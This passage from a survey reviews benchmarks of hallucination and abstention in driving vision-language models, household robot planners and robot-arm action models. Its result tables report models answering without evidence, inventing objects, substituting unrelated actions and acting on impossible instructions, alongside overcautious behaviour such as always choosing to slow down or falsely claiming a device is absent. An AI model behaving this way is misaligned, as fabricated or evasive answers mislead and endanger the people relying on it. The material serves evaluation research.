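| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |

For perception, GPT-4o scored half a percentage point higher without images, a difference of one question out of 200. Always choosing "going ahead" would have given it 50%. The questions also hint at the answer by giving the object's location, since an object near the edge of a side camera's image is more likely to be travelling in some directions than others. Xie and colleagues mapped Qwen2-VL-7B's answers by camera and position and concluded that the model could be guessing from this information.

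The behaviour columns are harder to interpret. With four options, random choice gives 25%, and no model did much better than that even with clean images. A score that starts near chance can't fall much further when the images go black. It may be stable because the model couldn't read the scene even in clean images, or because the task is unreasonable. People also got about 30% of these questions wrong, probably because a still image often doesn't show what a car will do next.

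The comparison with people is more informative for the corrupted images. On the 0-to-100 scale, corruption lowered people's scores from 47.7 to 38.3 for perception and from 69.5 to 54.1 for behaviour, while the models' averages fell by 0.7 and 1.6 points. (People gave no written explanations, which lowered their perception scores.) If fog hides part of a scene from people but makes no difference to a model, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the scene, given its scores on black images, although it may see through fog unusually well.

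Yan and colleagues, whose benchmark is described below, reran DriveBench's weather conditions with the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its accuracy on behaviour questions was 60.5% on both clean and dark images, and 56.8% in fog. Its accuracy on perception questions fell from 42.8% on clean images to 36.2% in darkness. The newer model still lost little accuracy in most conditions, but the rerun had no black-image test, so it can't show how much of the remaining score depended on the images.

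### Do models know that they can't see?

A model that keeps answering in thick fog might have failed to detect the fog, or might have detected it and answered anyway. Xie and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in two ways.

When the question mentioned the corruption, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day", GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of corruption, by about 8 points on average, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by an average of 19.6 points. The written answers partly explain the drop. Some models replied that they couldn't determine an object's movement because a camera had failed, and the scoring counted this as wrong even though it is the answer a passenger would want. When the question didn't mention the corruption, the models seldom acknowledged it and often wrote as if they could see the scene.

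They then asked the models directly which kind of corruption was present.

| Kind of corruption | GPT-4o | Best model | DriveLM-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | 57.2% | 76.7% (Qwen2-VL-7B) | 21.2% |
| Objects on the lens | 29.3% | 50.8% (InternVL2) | 21.3% |
| Sensor faults | 44.3% | 52.3% (Qwen2-VL-72B) | 9.0% |
| Motion | 34.3% | 79.8% (LLaVA-1.5-13B) | 22.3% |
| Transmission | 36.8% | 44.8% (Qwen2-VL-72B) | 17.5% |

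LLaVA-1.5-13B recognised motion blur best of all, but it answered "going ahead" to the driving questions in every condition. A failure to detect the blur therefore doesn't fully explain its answers. Developers who want a model to be cautious in poor visibility can't assume that being able to name the weather will affect its other answers.

Corrupting the images can also lead a model to a correct answer for a bad reason. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to say the car was "driving fast" when they artificially blurred the images. In one example, the car really was driving fast, and the judge gave the answer 100 out of 100.

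How much an image matters also depends on the question set. Mammen and colleagues applied the same artificial glare to the images in four sets. Gemma4-E4B's accuracy hardly changed on the French driving-theory questions (55.2% to 54.7%), but it fell from 38.0% to 29.8% on questions from NuScenes-QA, which depend more on counting and locating objects. LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost one point on the theory questions and 7.3 on NuScenes-QA. A VLM can probably answer some theory questions from knowledge of the rules, as a learner driver can. DriveFusionQA, which was trained on driving questions, gained a point on NuScenes-QA under glare, but its uncertainty score became worse at identifying its errors.

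### Removing the evidence but leaving the picture

DriveBench's multiple-choice questions required the model to choose an option even when the image was black. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) instead lets the model answer by abstaining. Its benchmark, DriveAnswer, has 20,151 questions about 802 nuScenes scenes, and the model receives each question twice.

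For the question "Is the pedestrian stationary or moving?", the model gets several frames taken at different times in the strong version, which are enough to justify an answer. In the weak version, it gets a single frame, which may show the pedestrian clearly but doesn't show whether she is moving, so the correct response is to abstain. The images have no added blur or fog, and in about 60% of the weak versions, every object named in the question is still visible.

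The main score, pair success, is the share of questions for which the model answers the strong version correctly and abstains on the weak one. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. The unsupported-answer rate is the share of weak versions that the model answers. The needless-abstention rate is the share of strong versions on which it abstains.

The researchers tested five models on 2,830 questions from 38 scenes that they had set aside.

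| Model | Strong version correct | Pair success | Unsupported answers | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 17.4% | 50.7% | 11.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 13.7% | 55.9% | 13.2% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 14.1% | 59.0% | 17.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 8.6% | 70.6% | 6.6% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-ER both answered about half or more of the questions for which they lacked evidence. An ordinary question set would miss this because it would produce only the first column of figures, where both models look moderately good.

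Results were worst on questions about motion. Qwen3-VL-8B got 83.2% of the strong versions right but also answered 98.3% of the weak ones, so its pair success was 1.1%. It almost always gave an answer about movement, even without frames to compare. On questions about moving status, DriveLM gives credit for such guesses when they are right. A model that guesses this way in a car could report that a pedestrian at the kerb is standing still when she has begun to step out.

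DriveAnswer also has a separate group of questions about whether to proceed, slow down or stop. Four of the five models answered every weak version of these questions. The answers are unbalanced here too, because always choosing "slow" would be right for 77% of the strong versions in the test.

A black-image test would have missed much of this behaviour, because Gemma-4-12B abstained far more reliably when it had no image than when the image was not enough to answer the question. When the researchers removed the images but kept the text and the camera and time labels, it abstained on 96.4% of the strong versions. With images, it still answered 30% of the weak versions. GPT-4o's result without images in DriveBench was very different, but Gemma-4-12B is newer and was allowed to abstain, so either change could explain the difference.

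Locating the right objects didn't ensure correct responses either. The researchers asked models to draw a box around each piece of evidence, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Qwen3-VL-8B located all the evidence for 47.4% of questions, slightly more than Gemma-4-12B's 43.2%, but its pair success was less than half as high. Gemma both located all the evidence and gave a correct pair of responses for only 21.6% of questions, and Qwen did so for 7.5%. The other three models located almost nothing, but they usually reported correctly whether an object was present, so some of their failures may come from the required box format.

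Training Gemma-4-12B on pairs from other nuScenes scenes raised its pair success from 44.4% to 81.2% and cut its unsupported-answer rate from 30.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, pair success rose from 17.4% to 82.9% and the unsupported-answer rate fell from 50.7% to 1.7%. Needless abstentions also became rarer, so the models had not simply learned to decline more often. Adding training on boxes raised the share of questions with both a correct response and complete evidence to about 62% for each model.

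These gains may not carry over to other cameras or cities. The training and test questions follow the same rules, which leave clues to the answers. If the weak version of a motion question has fewer frames, a model can learn to abstain when there are few frames, regardless of what they show. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das ran their no-image control only on the untrained Gemma. Running it on the trained models would show how much they rely on such clues.

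The labels seem fairly sound. A reviewer checked 120 questions and agreed that the strong version was sufficient in 117 cases and that the weak version was insufficient in 117. The reviewer found the object named in the question unclear in nine cases.

### Real bad weather

Artificial fog only approximates bad weather, because real fog also affects lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and real snow covers lane markings. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real rain, sleet, snow and fog from K-Radar, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar data. It converts the lidar and radar data into overhead images so that ordinary VLMs can use them. It tests 14 existing models, without extra training, on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions based on about 1,300 frames.

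Some questions ask whether an object is fully, partly or not at all observable in the camera, lidar or radar image. Others ask which sensor gives the best view and whether the sensors agree. The benchmark then tests whether models can locate objects, identify the main risk, choose a cautious fallback action and judge whether a proposed path is safe. A model can get full marks for caution by choosing to slow down, but the benchmark does not score abstention.

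| Model | Judging what is observable | Identifying the risk | Cautious fallback | Judging a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 68.3% | 99.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 41.9% | 53.3% | 92.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.8% | 55.1% | 99.5% | 60.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14.3% | 56.8% | 99.6% | 42.5% |

Yan and colleagues interpret this as a paradox, in which models know that they should be careful but not what is dangerous. But Alpamayo 1.5 was very poor at judging what was observable and almost perfect at choosing a cautious action, so its caution can hardly depend on recognising poor visibility. A simpler explanation is that it picks the most careful option regardless of the scene, since a model that always did this could get a similar score. This would be the same problem as "going straight", only with a safer-sounding answer, and testing the model without images would help to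 show whether the explanation is right.

Such caution is still useful, since slowing down in fog is usually right. But a car that brakes for every patch of mist endangers the traffic behind it, and the low scores for judging paths suggest that these models would struggle to tell when it is safe to keep driving.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead also warrants some caution. InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B drafted the labels and questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro refined them, and all three models also took the test. People with doctoral-level training checked every question against the sensor data, which reduces the risk of errors, but the questions may still favor the models that helped write them.

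GPT-5 was better at judging observability in sleet (53.6%) than in normal weather (39.6%), although the paper reports a clear decline in performance from normal to bad weather. Two different models also have identical figures for all five weather conditions, probably because of a copying error.

Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the benchmark's training questions. Training on normal-weather questions alone raised its accuracy at judging paths from 52.2% to 98.1%. Such a large jump suggests that the safe and unsafe paths may differ in some regular way that the model learned from the question templates.

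### Other tests from 2026

Several newer benchmarks are designed to locate the step at which an answer goes wrong. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 6,650 questions about objects, whole scenes and decisions, so an evaluator can check whether a bad decision follows from a perception error. *CCTVBench* (2026) tests whether answers to contrasting questions about traffic videos are consistent. Mammen and colleagues also mention USB, which applies 20 kinds of disturbance to unstructured driving scenes, and AWDB, which uses videos of winter driving.

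A model's reasoning can contain errors that nobody would think to ask about. Nguyen and colleagues (not the group behind DriveAnswer) measured hallucinations in the text that ORION and two Alpamayo models write before they drive. When a stopped car was nearby but not blocking the road, Alpamayo v1.5 hallucinated in 21.7% of cases and the older Alpamayo R1 in 34.5%. Most of these errors were invented actions by a real vehicle, such as a white sedan "overtaking in the left lane". A model that makes this error would still correctly answer "yes" if asked whether there was a car.

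One of ORION's most common errors was a phantom car that kept appearing at the same coordinates. Even after Nguyen and colleagues excluded this car from their counts, ORION hallucinated in about half of the cases with a nearby pedestrian in its lane.

### What a correct answer says about driving

Fixed questions expose specific weaknesses well. Every model gets the same scene, and the evaluator can black out an image or withhold a frame while changing nothing else, which is hard to arrange on a road. If a model states that a pedestrian is moving after seeing one photograph, the error is clear, and its developer can try to correct it before anyone puts the model in a car. Comparing a model's results on a balanced set with the best constant answer and with a run without images can also show that its answers depend on what its cameras record.

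A good score supports a much weaker conclusion, because the question directs the model's attention to a pedestrian, a traffic light or a particular spot in the image. A model in control of a car has to notice the pedestrian without being told to look for one. What a model says may also have little to do with how it steers, as the earlier experiments on ORION showed. Xie and colleagues therefore leave open whether their findings hold for models that output paths, and Yan and colleagues say that multiple-choice accuracy is not the same as closed-loop planning performance.

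Abstaining also has different consequences in a moving car. In DriveAnswer, a model that declines to say whether a pedestrian is moving gets full credit, and the question ends there. If a model abstains while driving, the car keeps moving, so someone must have chosen its default action. Whether a model abstains may not depend on the road. When Ramabadran and colleagues had general-purpose models steer a real Toyota, the task description and the format of the car's data together determined whether the models would drive or refuse.

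## Do household robot planners invent objects when a task cannot be done?

Language-model planners for household robots often produce a plan even when the task is impossible. The robot could decline at much less risk than a moving car, because it can usually stand still while it asks a question. If a planner is told to start a washing machine in a home that has none, it may write a goal for the missing machine or, as in the case described earlier, turn on the shower instead. A program can catch the first error by comparing the plan with a list of what is in the room, but this check misses the second error because everything in the plan exists.

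### A room as a list

VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR are simulated homes for testing whether a character or robot can do chores. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) puts both into one text format so that language models can plan in them. The format represents a room as a fixed set of objects and a set of true-or-false statements about them. Some statements describe the state of one object, such as open(washing machine), and others relate two objects, such as inside(soap, cupboard). Actions change which statements are true.

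A plan for doing the laundry then goes through three checks:

1. A program looks up every object and action in the plan. A name that isn't on the lists counts as a hallucination.
2. The simulator runs the plan and stops at an impossible step, such as taking soap from a closed cupboard.
3. The program checks whether the goal statements, such as on(washing machine), are true at the end.

If the planner returns only a goal and no steps, nothing runs, and the program compares the goal with a reference goal.

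Li and colleagues used 338 instructions in VirtualHome, with an average of 8.8 steps, and 100 in BEHAVIOR, with an average of 14.6. All of these tasks were possible, and invented names were fairly rare. GPT-4o used one in 2.0% of its VirtualHome plans and 1.0% of its BEHAVIOR plans, while it left out a necessary step in 15.1% and 36.0%. Some other models did worse in VirtualHome, where Claude 3 Opus used an invented name in 17.0% of plans. (These models date from 2024.)

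Other tests of household planning check different things. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent can find an object only by visiting the right place and, if necessary, opening it. According to *PACE* (2026), the game responds to any command it doesn't accept with "Nothing happens.", and success is all or nothing. A command that names an invented object therefore wastes a step, but the final score doesn't distinguish it from any other wasted step. ProgPrompt (2023) prompts a language model to write its plan as a short program that can check conditions before acting. Running these programs in VirtualHome shows how many steps are executable and whether the goal is met at the end. RoboEval runs model-written programs for mobile robots in a simple simulator and checks the order of events, for example that the robot asked somebody a question before reporting the answer.

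*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses images of real scenes, so it has no simulator to run a plan in. Instead, a multimodal model predicts the effect of each step and checks the plan against a human-made chart of which steps depend on which. This method allows realistic scenes, but the model can be wrong about what is in the image.

### Four ways to make the room and the task disagree

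*HEAL*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, alters the tasks from *Embodied Agent Interface* to test what planners do when a task doesn't fit the room. The planner returns only a goal, and any object or state in the goal that isn't on the room list counts as a hallucination.

The researchers made four kinds of change, producing 2,574 prompts.

| Change | Example | Correct response | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
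| Distractor added to the task | "Be sure not to bump into the printer", in a room with no printer | The original goal | 438 |
| Needed object removed from the room | "Place the books into the carton", with no books listed | No plan | 1,260 |
| Objects renamed with synonyms | The task mentions a bucket, but the room list has a "pail" | The original goal, with the new names | 438 |
| Room swapped for an unrelated one | "Place book on the shelf", in a room with a scanner, a table and a floor | No plan | 438 |

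GPT-4o generated the distractors and synonyms. The 12 models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini and several small open-weight models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

The next table gives their CHAIR scores for objects in VirtualHome, meaning the percentage of mentioned objects that were not in the room.

| Model | Unchanged | Distractor | Object removed | Synonyms | Room swapped |
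|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

GPT-4o mostly ignored distractors, while Llama-3-8B did much worse with them. In the swapped rooms, where nothing the task needed was available, the two models were almost equally bad. A low hallucination rate on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a planner will handle an impossible one.

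Most models had lower rates in BEHAVIOR, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to its more literal task descriptions. A BEHAVIOR task might be to put a modem under a table, while a VirtualHome task might be to write an email, which requires the planner to infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard. GPT-4o still had a rate of 31.9% in swapped BEHAVIOR rooms, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored zero.

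Invented states were less common than invented objects, partly because none of the changes targeted states. One model set a chair's goal state to "ARRANGED", which wasn't one of the states a chair could have.

The written reasoning of two small models suggests that they detected the missing objects but added them anyway. Given a laundry task in a room with a table, a cupboard and a plate, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote that no washing machine was listed but that the task implied one, and added it to the goal. Similar reasoning may explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash invented about twice as many objects in swapped rooms with thinking on as with it off. Thinking did help with synonyms, so it seems to make the planner better at matching names but also more likely to justify continuing when an object is missing.

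Adding an image of the room to a text list helped a little. In a small experiment with distractors, the researchers gave three VLMs the room as an image, as a text list or as both. Gemma-3-12b mentioned 36.7% of the distractors with only the image, 33.0% with only the list and 24.1% with both. The other two models followed the same pattern. A text list made by a simulator also has no perception errors, whereas one made from a real robot's cameras would.

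### Two scores that can disagree

*HEAL* measures invented objects in a second way, which it calls POPE. Unlike the original yes-or-no test, this version doesn't question the model at all. It checks the finished plan for each object known to be absent, with questions such as "Is a washing machine mentioned?", and calculates

(absent objects that the plan mentions) / (absent objects asked about).

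This measure is an error rate, so lower scores are better, unlike on the original. It also has no questions about objects that are present, so an empty plan gets a perfect score of zero even when the task is possible.

The two scores for Gemma-2-9b in swapped rooms point in opposite directions:

| Simulator | CHAIR | *HEAL*'s POPE |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | 52.6% | 66.8% |
| BEHAVIOR | 73.1% | 19.7% |

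By CHAIR, Gemma hallucinated more in BEHAVIOR. By the other score, it hallucinated less than a third as much there.

The two scores can disagree because CHAIR divides by the number of objects the plan mentions, while *HEAL*'s POPE divides by the number of missing objects the task needs. Suppose a task needs ten objects, all missing, and the plan mentions only two of them. CHAIR is 2/2, or 100%, and POPE is 2/10, or 20%. Suppose another task needs three missing objects, and the plan mentions two of them along with two objects that are in the room. CHAIR is 2/4, or 50%, and POPE is 2/3, or 67%. The second plan does better on CHAIR and much worse on POPE, although both plans name two missing objects.

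Something similar probably explains Gemma's results. According to *Embodied Agent Interface*, BEHAVIOR tasks average 6.7 goals and VirtualHome tasks 2.4, so BEHAVIOR probably has more missing objects to ask about. CHAIR measures how much of what the planner wrote was unsupported, and *HEAL*'s POPE measures how many of the missing objects the planner included. Neither measures the share of plans that contain at least one invented object, which would be the easiest figure to relate to a robot's failures.

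### Telling the planner that it is wrong

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two ways of correcting three small models after their first answer. With Knowledge-Augmented Feedback, they told the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to try again. With Self-Correcting Woodpecker, they named the invented objects, as in "The scene does not contain a washing machine". For VirtualHome, the table gives the percentage of absent objects that the plans mentioned (*HEAL*'s POPE).

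| Model and change | First answer | General feedback | Objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, distractor | 60.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9b, distractor | 81.0 | 65.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distractor | 72.7 | 47.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, room swapped | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b, room swapped | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, room swapped | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

Feedback that named the missing objects almost eliminated distractors from the plans, because the planner could remove them and still do the task. In the swapped rooms, removing every missing object would leave nothing to plan, and the models often kept some of them after the feedback.

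The second method's results are less encouraging when measured by CHAIR. Gemma's CHAIR score in swapped rooms was 38.8% after general feedback and 38.2% after feedback that named the objects. Qwen's score was slightly worse after the more specific feedback (20.8%, compared with 18.9% after general feedback).

A robot can use the same kind of check while it works. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) compares each proposed action with a map of known objects and prompts the planner again if the action refers to an object that isn't on the map. For simpler mistakes, such as trying to take an apple from a closed container, the program adds the missing "open" step itself. This check needs no second AI model to recognise a false name, but its accuracy depends on the map.

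### Is a "washer" a washing machine?

*HEAL* counts a hallucination if the room list contains a "washer" and the planner uses the name "washing machine". Liu and colleagues' definition wouldn't, because it requires a false claim about the world, and the machine is there. The planner has failed to use the exact name that the next program needs. That can stop a robot from working, but a developer can probably fix it with a table of equivalent names.

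In one case, a planner's goal placed the "bucket" next to the basin and the detergent inside the "pail", although the bucket and the pail were the same object. The planner had evidently linked the two words but didn't stick to one. Some of the synonyms were also loose. For example, the sample answer that the researchers gave GPT-4o as a guide renames a dining room as a "mess hall".

Counting synonym errors together with invented objects can distort comparisons between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher CHAIR score than Llama-3-8B when objects had new names (31.0% against 17.0%), but a much lower one when the objects were absent (14.4% against 38.5%). The second result matters more for a robot that might go looking for an absent object.

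Distractors can also lead planners to hallucinate. When the task said not to bump into a printer that wasn't there, one planner added the goal "not touching the printer". This counts as a hallucination because the goal mentions an absent object. The robot would satisfy the goal whatever it did, so the mistake is harmless unless the robot starts searching for the printer.

Misusing an object that is there, like the shower, is more serious, but *HEAL* doesn't count it as a hallucination. Another planner, asked to pick up and stroke a cat in a home without one, wrote that the goal couldn't be fulfilled and then set a goal of picking up a pair of trousers. To measure how often planners might be misusing real objects, Chakraborty and colleagues took only the outputs without hallucinations and counted those that were empty or refused the task.

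| Model | Needed object removed | Room swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 17.3% |

In swapped rooms, 83% of Mistral Large's clean outputs were plans for something other than the task. The figures for removed objects are harder to judge because a robot can sometimes do part of a job. For example, loading the clothes when there is no soap isn't obviously wrong, but *HEAL* counts only an empty plan or a refusal as correct.

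The study doesn't execute these goals. In a working robot, the program that turns goals into movements would probably reject a washing machine that isn't on its list, and the robot would do nothing. The program would accept the goal of turning on the shower, and the robot might carry it out, which could flood the bathroom. *HEAL*'s main scores penalise the first error, which is easier to block, but miss the second.

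### Does the robot decline?

Several newer tests measure abstention directly. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of results. It tested VLMs on 1,250 images from robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated. Some instructions mention a missing object, such as a rubber duck, and others don't make clear which of several blocks to move. Others ask for impossible actions, contradict themselves or require a sense the robot lacks, such as smell.

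For the dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each image and suggested objects that were absent from it. Fixed rules then selected a reason to abstain, and templates turned that reason into an instruction. GPT-5.4 Mini classified each answer as acting or abstaining, and its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 sampled answers.

| Model | All instructions declined | Missing object | Ambiguous object |
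|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.4 acted on nine out of ten instructions about objects that weren't in the picture. The best result came from an older model that *HEAL* had also included, and a model built for robotics came fourth. Newer models evidently aren't necessarily better at this, though all six models now have successors or competitors that would need separate testing. Claude may have had a small advantage on missing objects, because if it overlooked an object when describing an image, it would probably overlook it again during the test and get credit for declining.

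More reasoning made the problem worse here too. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 12.7% of the missing-object instructions with reasoning off and 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model find workarounds.

They also had GPT-5.4 Mini sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 chose one of several possible objects without asking. In 430 cases, it invented a target, including a red card that it described picking up from beside a box. In another 90, it substituted a lookalike, such as a toy apple for a real one. Most of the failures were thus unjustified choices or assumptions, and a count of invented objects would miss many of them.

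The judge's rules would also miss some cases, because they count "I would do X instead" as abstaining. A robot that said it would turn on the shower instead of the washing machine could get full credit for abstaining.

### Can a better prompt solve it?

In the standard prompt for this test, Yeke and colleagues told models to respond with what they would do to complete the task and didn't mention declining. When they added a paragraph saying that abstaining was valid and listing when to do it, the share of instructions that Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's share rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. Adding examples as well raised the shares to 93.6% and 88.6%. The low scores in the main test are therefore partly a result of the prompt, and a developer could raise them with a small addition to it.

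However, a robot that refused everything would score 100%, because the set contains no instruction that it should carry out. The results therefore don't show whether the improved prompt would also make a robot refuse to pick up a cup that is in plain view. *HELP* (2025) avoids this problem, much as DriveAnswer does in driving, by mixing 100 household commands that its robot arm can't carry out, such as "water the plants", with 100 that it can.

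How often a robot should decline depends partly on how often people ask for things it can't resolve. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), 50 people watched videos of homes and wrote questions for a robot. A review of 500 of these questions found that about 32.4% called for abstention. That rate is high, but a robot that always declined would still be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

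Declining immediately can also be a mistake, because a single image or a partial list doesn't show the whole home, and a missing mug may be in the next room. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests for this in navigation by replacing the target in an instruction with a plausible object that isn't there. The agent has to explore before it reports that it can't find the target, so the test covers both giving up too early and searching indefinitely. Plausible objects are probably also a harder test than the deliberately out-of-place ones in Yeke and colleagues' set.

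*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to give the right reason when it declines a request. The agents control household devices and don't move around. In one example, a son asks for less humidity in his room, but nothing in that room can lower it. The agent passes if it explains this, and fails if it turns on a device in the room where he is standing. Across all requests, possible and impossible, Gemini 3.1 Pro met the goal in 73.4% of cases, compared with 82.3% for people.

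Agents in this test also made the opposite mistake of claiming that a device did not exist when it did. When somebody said "my room", some agents never looked up who was speaking or which room was that person's. Most of these agents either chose a device in the room where the person was standing or reported that no suitable device existed. Such a refusal makes a false claim about the home, even though it may look cautious.

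## How are impossible or ungrounded robot movements measured?

A VLA that controls a robot arm outputs only numbers, such as how far to move or turn the gripper and whether to close it. Word-based scores don't apply to these numbers, so evaluators run the movement, usually in a simulator, and record what happens.

Suppose a robot is told to "put the mug on the shelf". A simulator can record whether the arm exceeds a joint or force limit (a constraint violation), whether it hits a glass on the way (a collision), whether the fingers close beside the mug (a missed grasp) and whether the mug ends up on the shelf (task success). An evaluator can also name a different object in the instruction and check whether the movement changes.

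Most researchers focus on task success. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers from 2023 to May 2026, found that 98.3% of them reported a success rate, but only 4.0% reported a safety measure, such as collisions or constraint violations. If success rate is the only measure, a robot that knocks over a glass and then shelves the mug still counts as successful.

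### Safe moves with a gap between them

Soh and Lim argue that some action hallucinations (movements that break physical constraints) come from the way models generate movement, so more data or a larger model would not remove them. The argument covers models that turn random noise into a movement, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1. Soh and Lim assume that the generator is given every relevant fact about the scene, so poor perception does not cause these hallucinations.

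Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and let a be its sideways move. Moves of −1 or less pass on the left, moves of 1 or more pass on the right, and anything in between hits the obstacle. The model draws a noise value z from a standard normal distribution and outputs a = g(z), where g is continuous, meaning its output never jumps as z changes. If one value of z gives −1.5 and another gives 1.5, g must pass through 0 between them. Noise values close to that point also give moves between −1 and 1, and they have positive probability, so a model that sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right must sometimes hit the obstacle.

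The collision rate depends on g, as five simple examples show.

| g(z) | Passes left | Hits obstacle | Passes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| 10z | 46.0% | 8.0% | 46.0% |
| 100z | 49.6% | 0.8% | 49.6% |
| 10z + 25 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| z − 1 if z is negative, otherwise z + 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A steeper function causes fewer collisions with the obstacle, but its output is more sensitive to small changes in the noise. Developers usually prefer smooth functions because they make training more stable. The fourth function avoids most collisions by almost never going left. The last one avoids them all because it jumps at zero, which violates the assumption that the function is continuous.

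Soh and Lim also derive a lower limit on the hallucination rate H for any number of separate groups of safe moves. Let p be the probability that the model produces a move from a given group, 2W the smallest gap between groups, L the fastest rate at which the move can change with the noise, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Apart from a small correction for extreme noise values,

H ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + W/L) − p]

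where the sum runs over the groups. For g(z) = 10z, W is 1, L is 10 and each p is 0.46, so the limit is 8.0%, exactly the rate in the table.

A model can avoid this barrier by choosing "left" or "right" in a separate, discrete step before it generates the movement. Some designs do this with discrete tokens, and others use a different expert network for each kind of movement. This choice can still be a bad one. The proof also doesn't cover models such as OpenVLA, which output the movement as a series of discrete tokens.

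The proof shows only that the error rate is above zero, which is fairly weak because a steep function can bring the rate below 1%. Soh and Lim trained diffusion and flow-matching generators (two methods that refine noise into a movement over several steps) on data with separate groups of valid actions, and hallucinations increased with the number of groups. This result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how many of a working robot's failures arise this way.

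### Tight tolerances and long tasks

The second barrier is precision. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, only a tiny fraction of the possible movements are correct. Suppose the robot's errors in the two horizontal directions are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The plug lands within 2 mm of the target 86% of the time, within 1 mm 39% of the time and within 0.5 mm only 12% of the time.

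In general, if the ideal movements form a k-dimensional set in a d-dimensional space, the chance of landing within a small distance δ of that set shrinks in proportion to δ^(d−k), unless the model concentrates its outputs. It can do this by compressing a wide range of noise into a tiny range of movements, or by mapping many separate regions of noise to the same movements. Diffusion and flow-matching models can spread the compression over many steps, and the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so precise movements take more steps but remain possible. A controller with touch sensing could also correct the last millimetre.

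Soh and Lim count any action outside the tolerance as a hallucination here. But closing a gripper on empty air is physically possible, so an evaluator who checks only for collisions and joint limits would not count it. Two laboratories using these different criteria could get very different hallucination rates from the same missed grasps.

The third barrier comes from long tasks. Suppose that at each step, the robot's chance of making a valid move from which it can still reach the goal in time is at most γ. Its chance of completing T steps is then at most γ^T, which is 37% for γ = 0.99 and T = 100. Only mistakes from which the robot can't recover count towards γ, so a missed grasp doesn't lower this limit if the robot has time to try again.

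Developers can have the model propose several plans and let a checker accept or reject them, but the checker makes mistakes. If it accepts at most 1% of bad plans, a robot that considers up to ten plans has at most a 10% chance of carrying out a bad one. Each extra proposal raises that limit. When good plans are exponentially rare, testing complete plans one at a time can also take exponentially many attempts. Soh and Lim recommend checking partial plans, so the system can drop bad branches early and search more in the promising ones.

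### Simulated tables and kitchens

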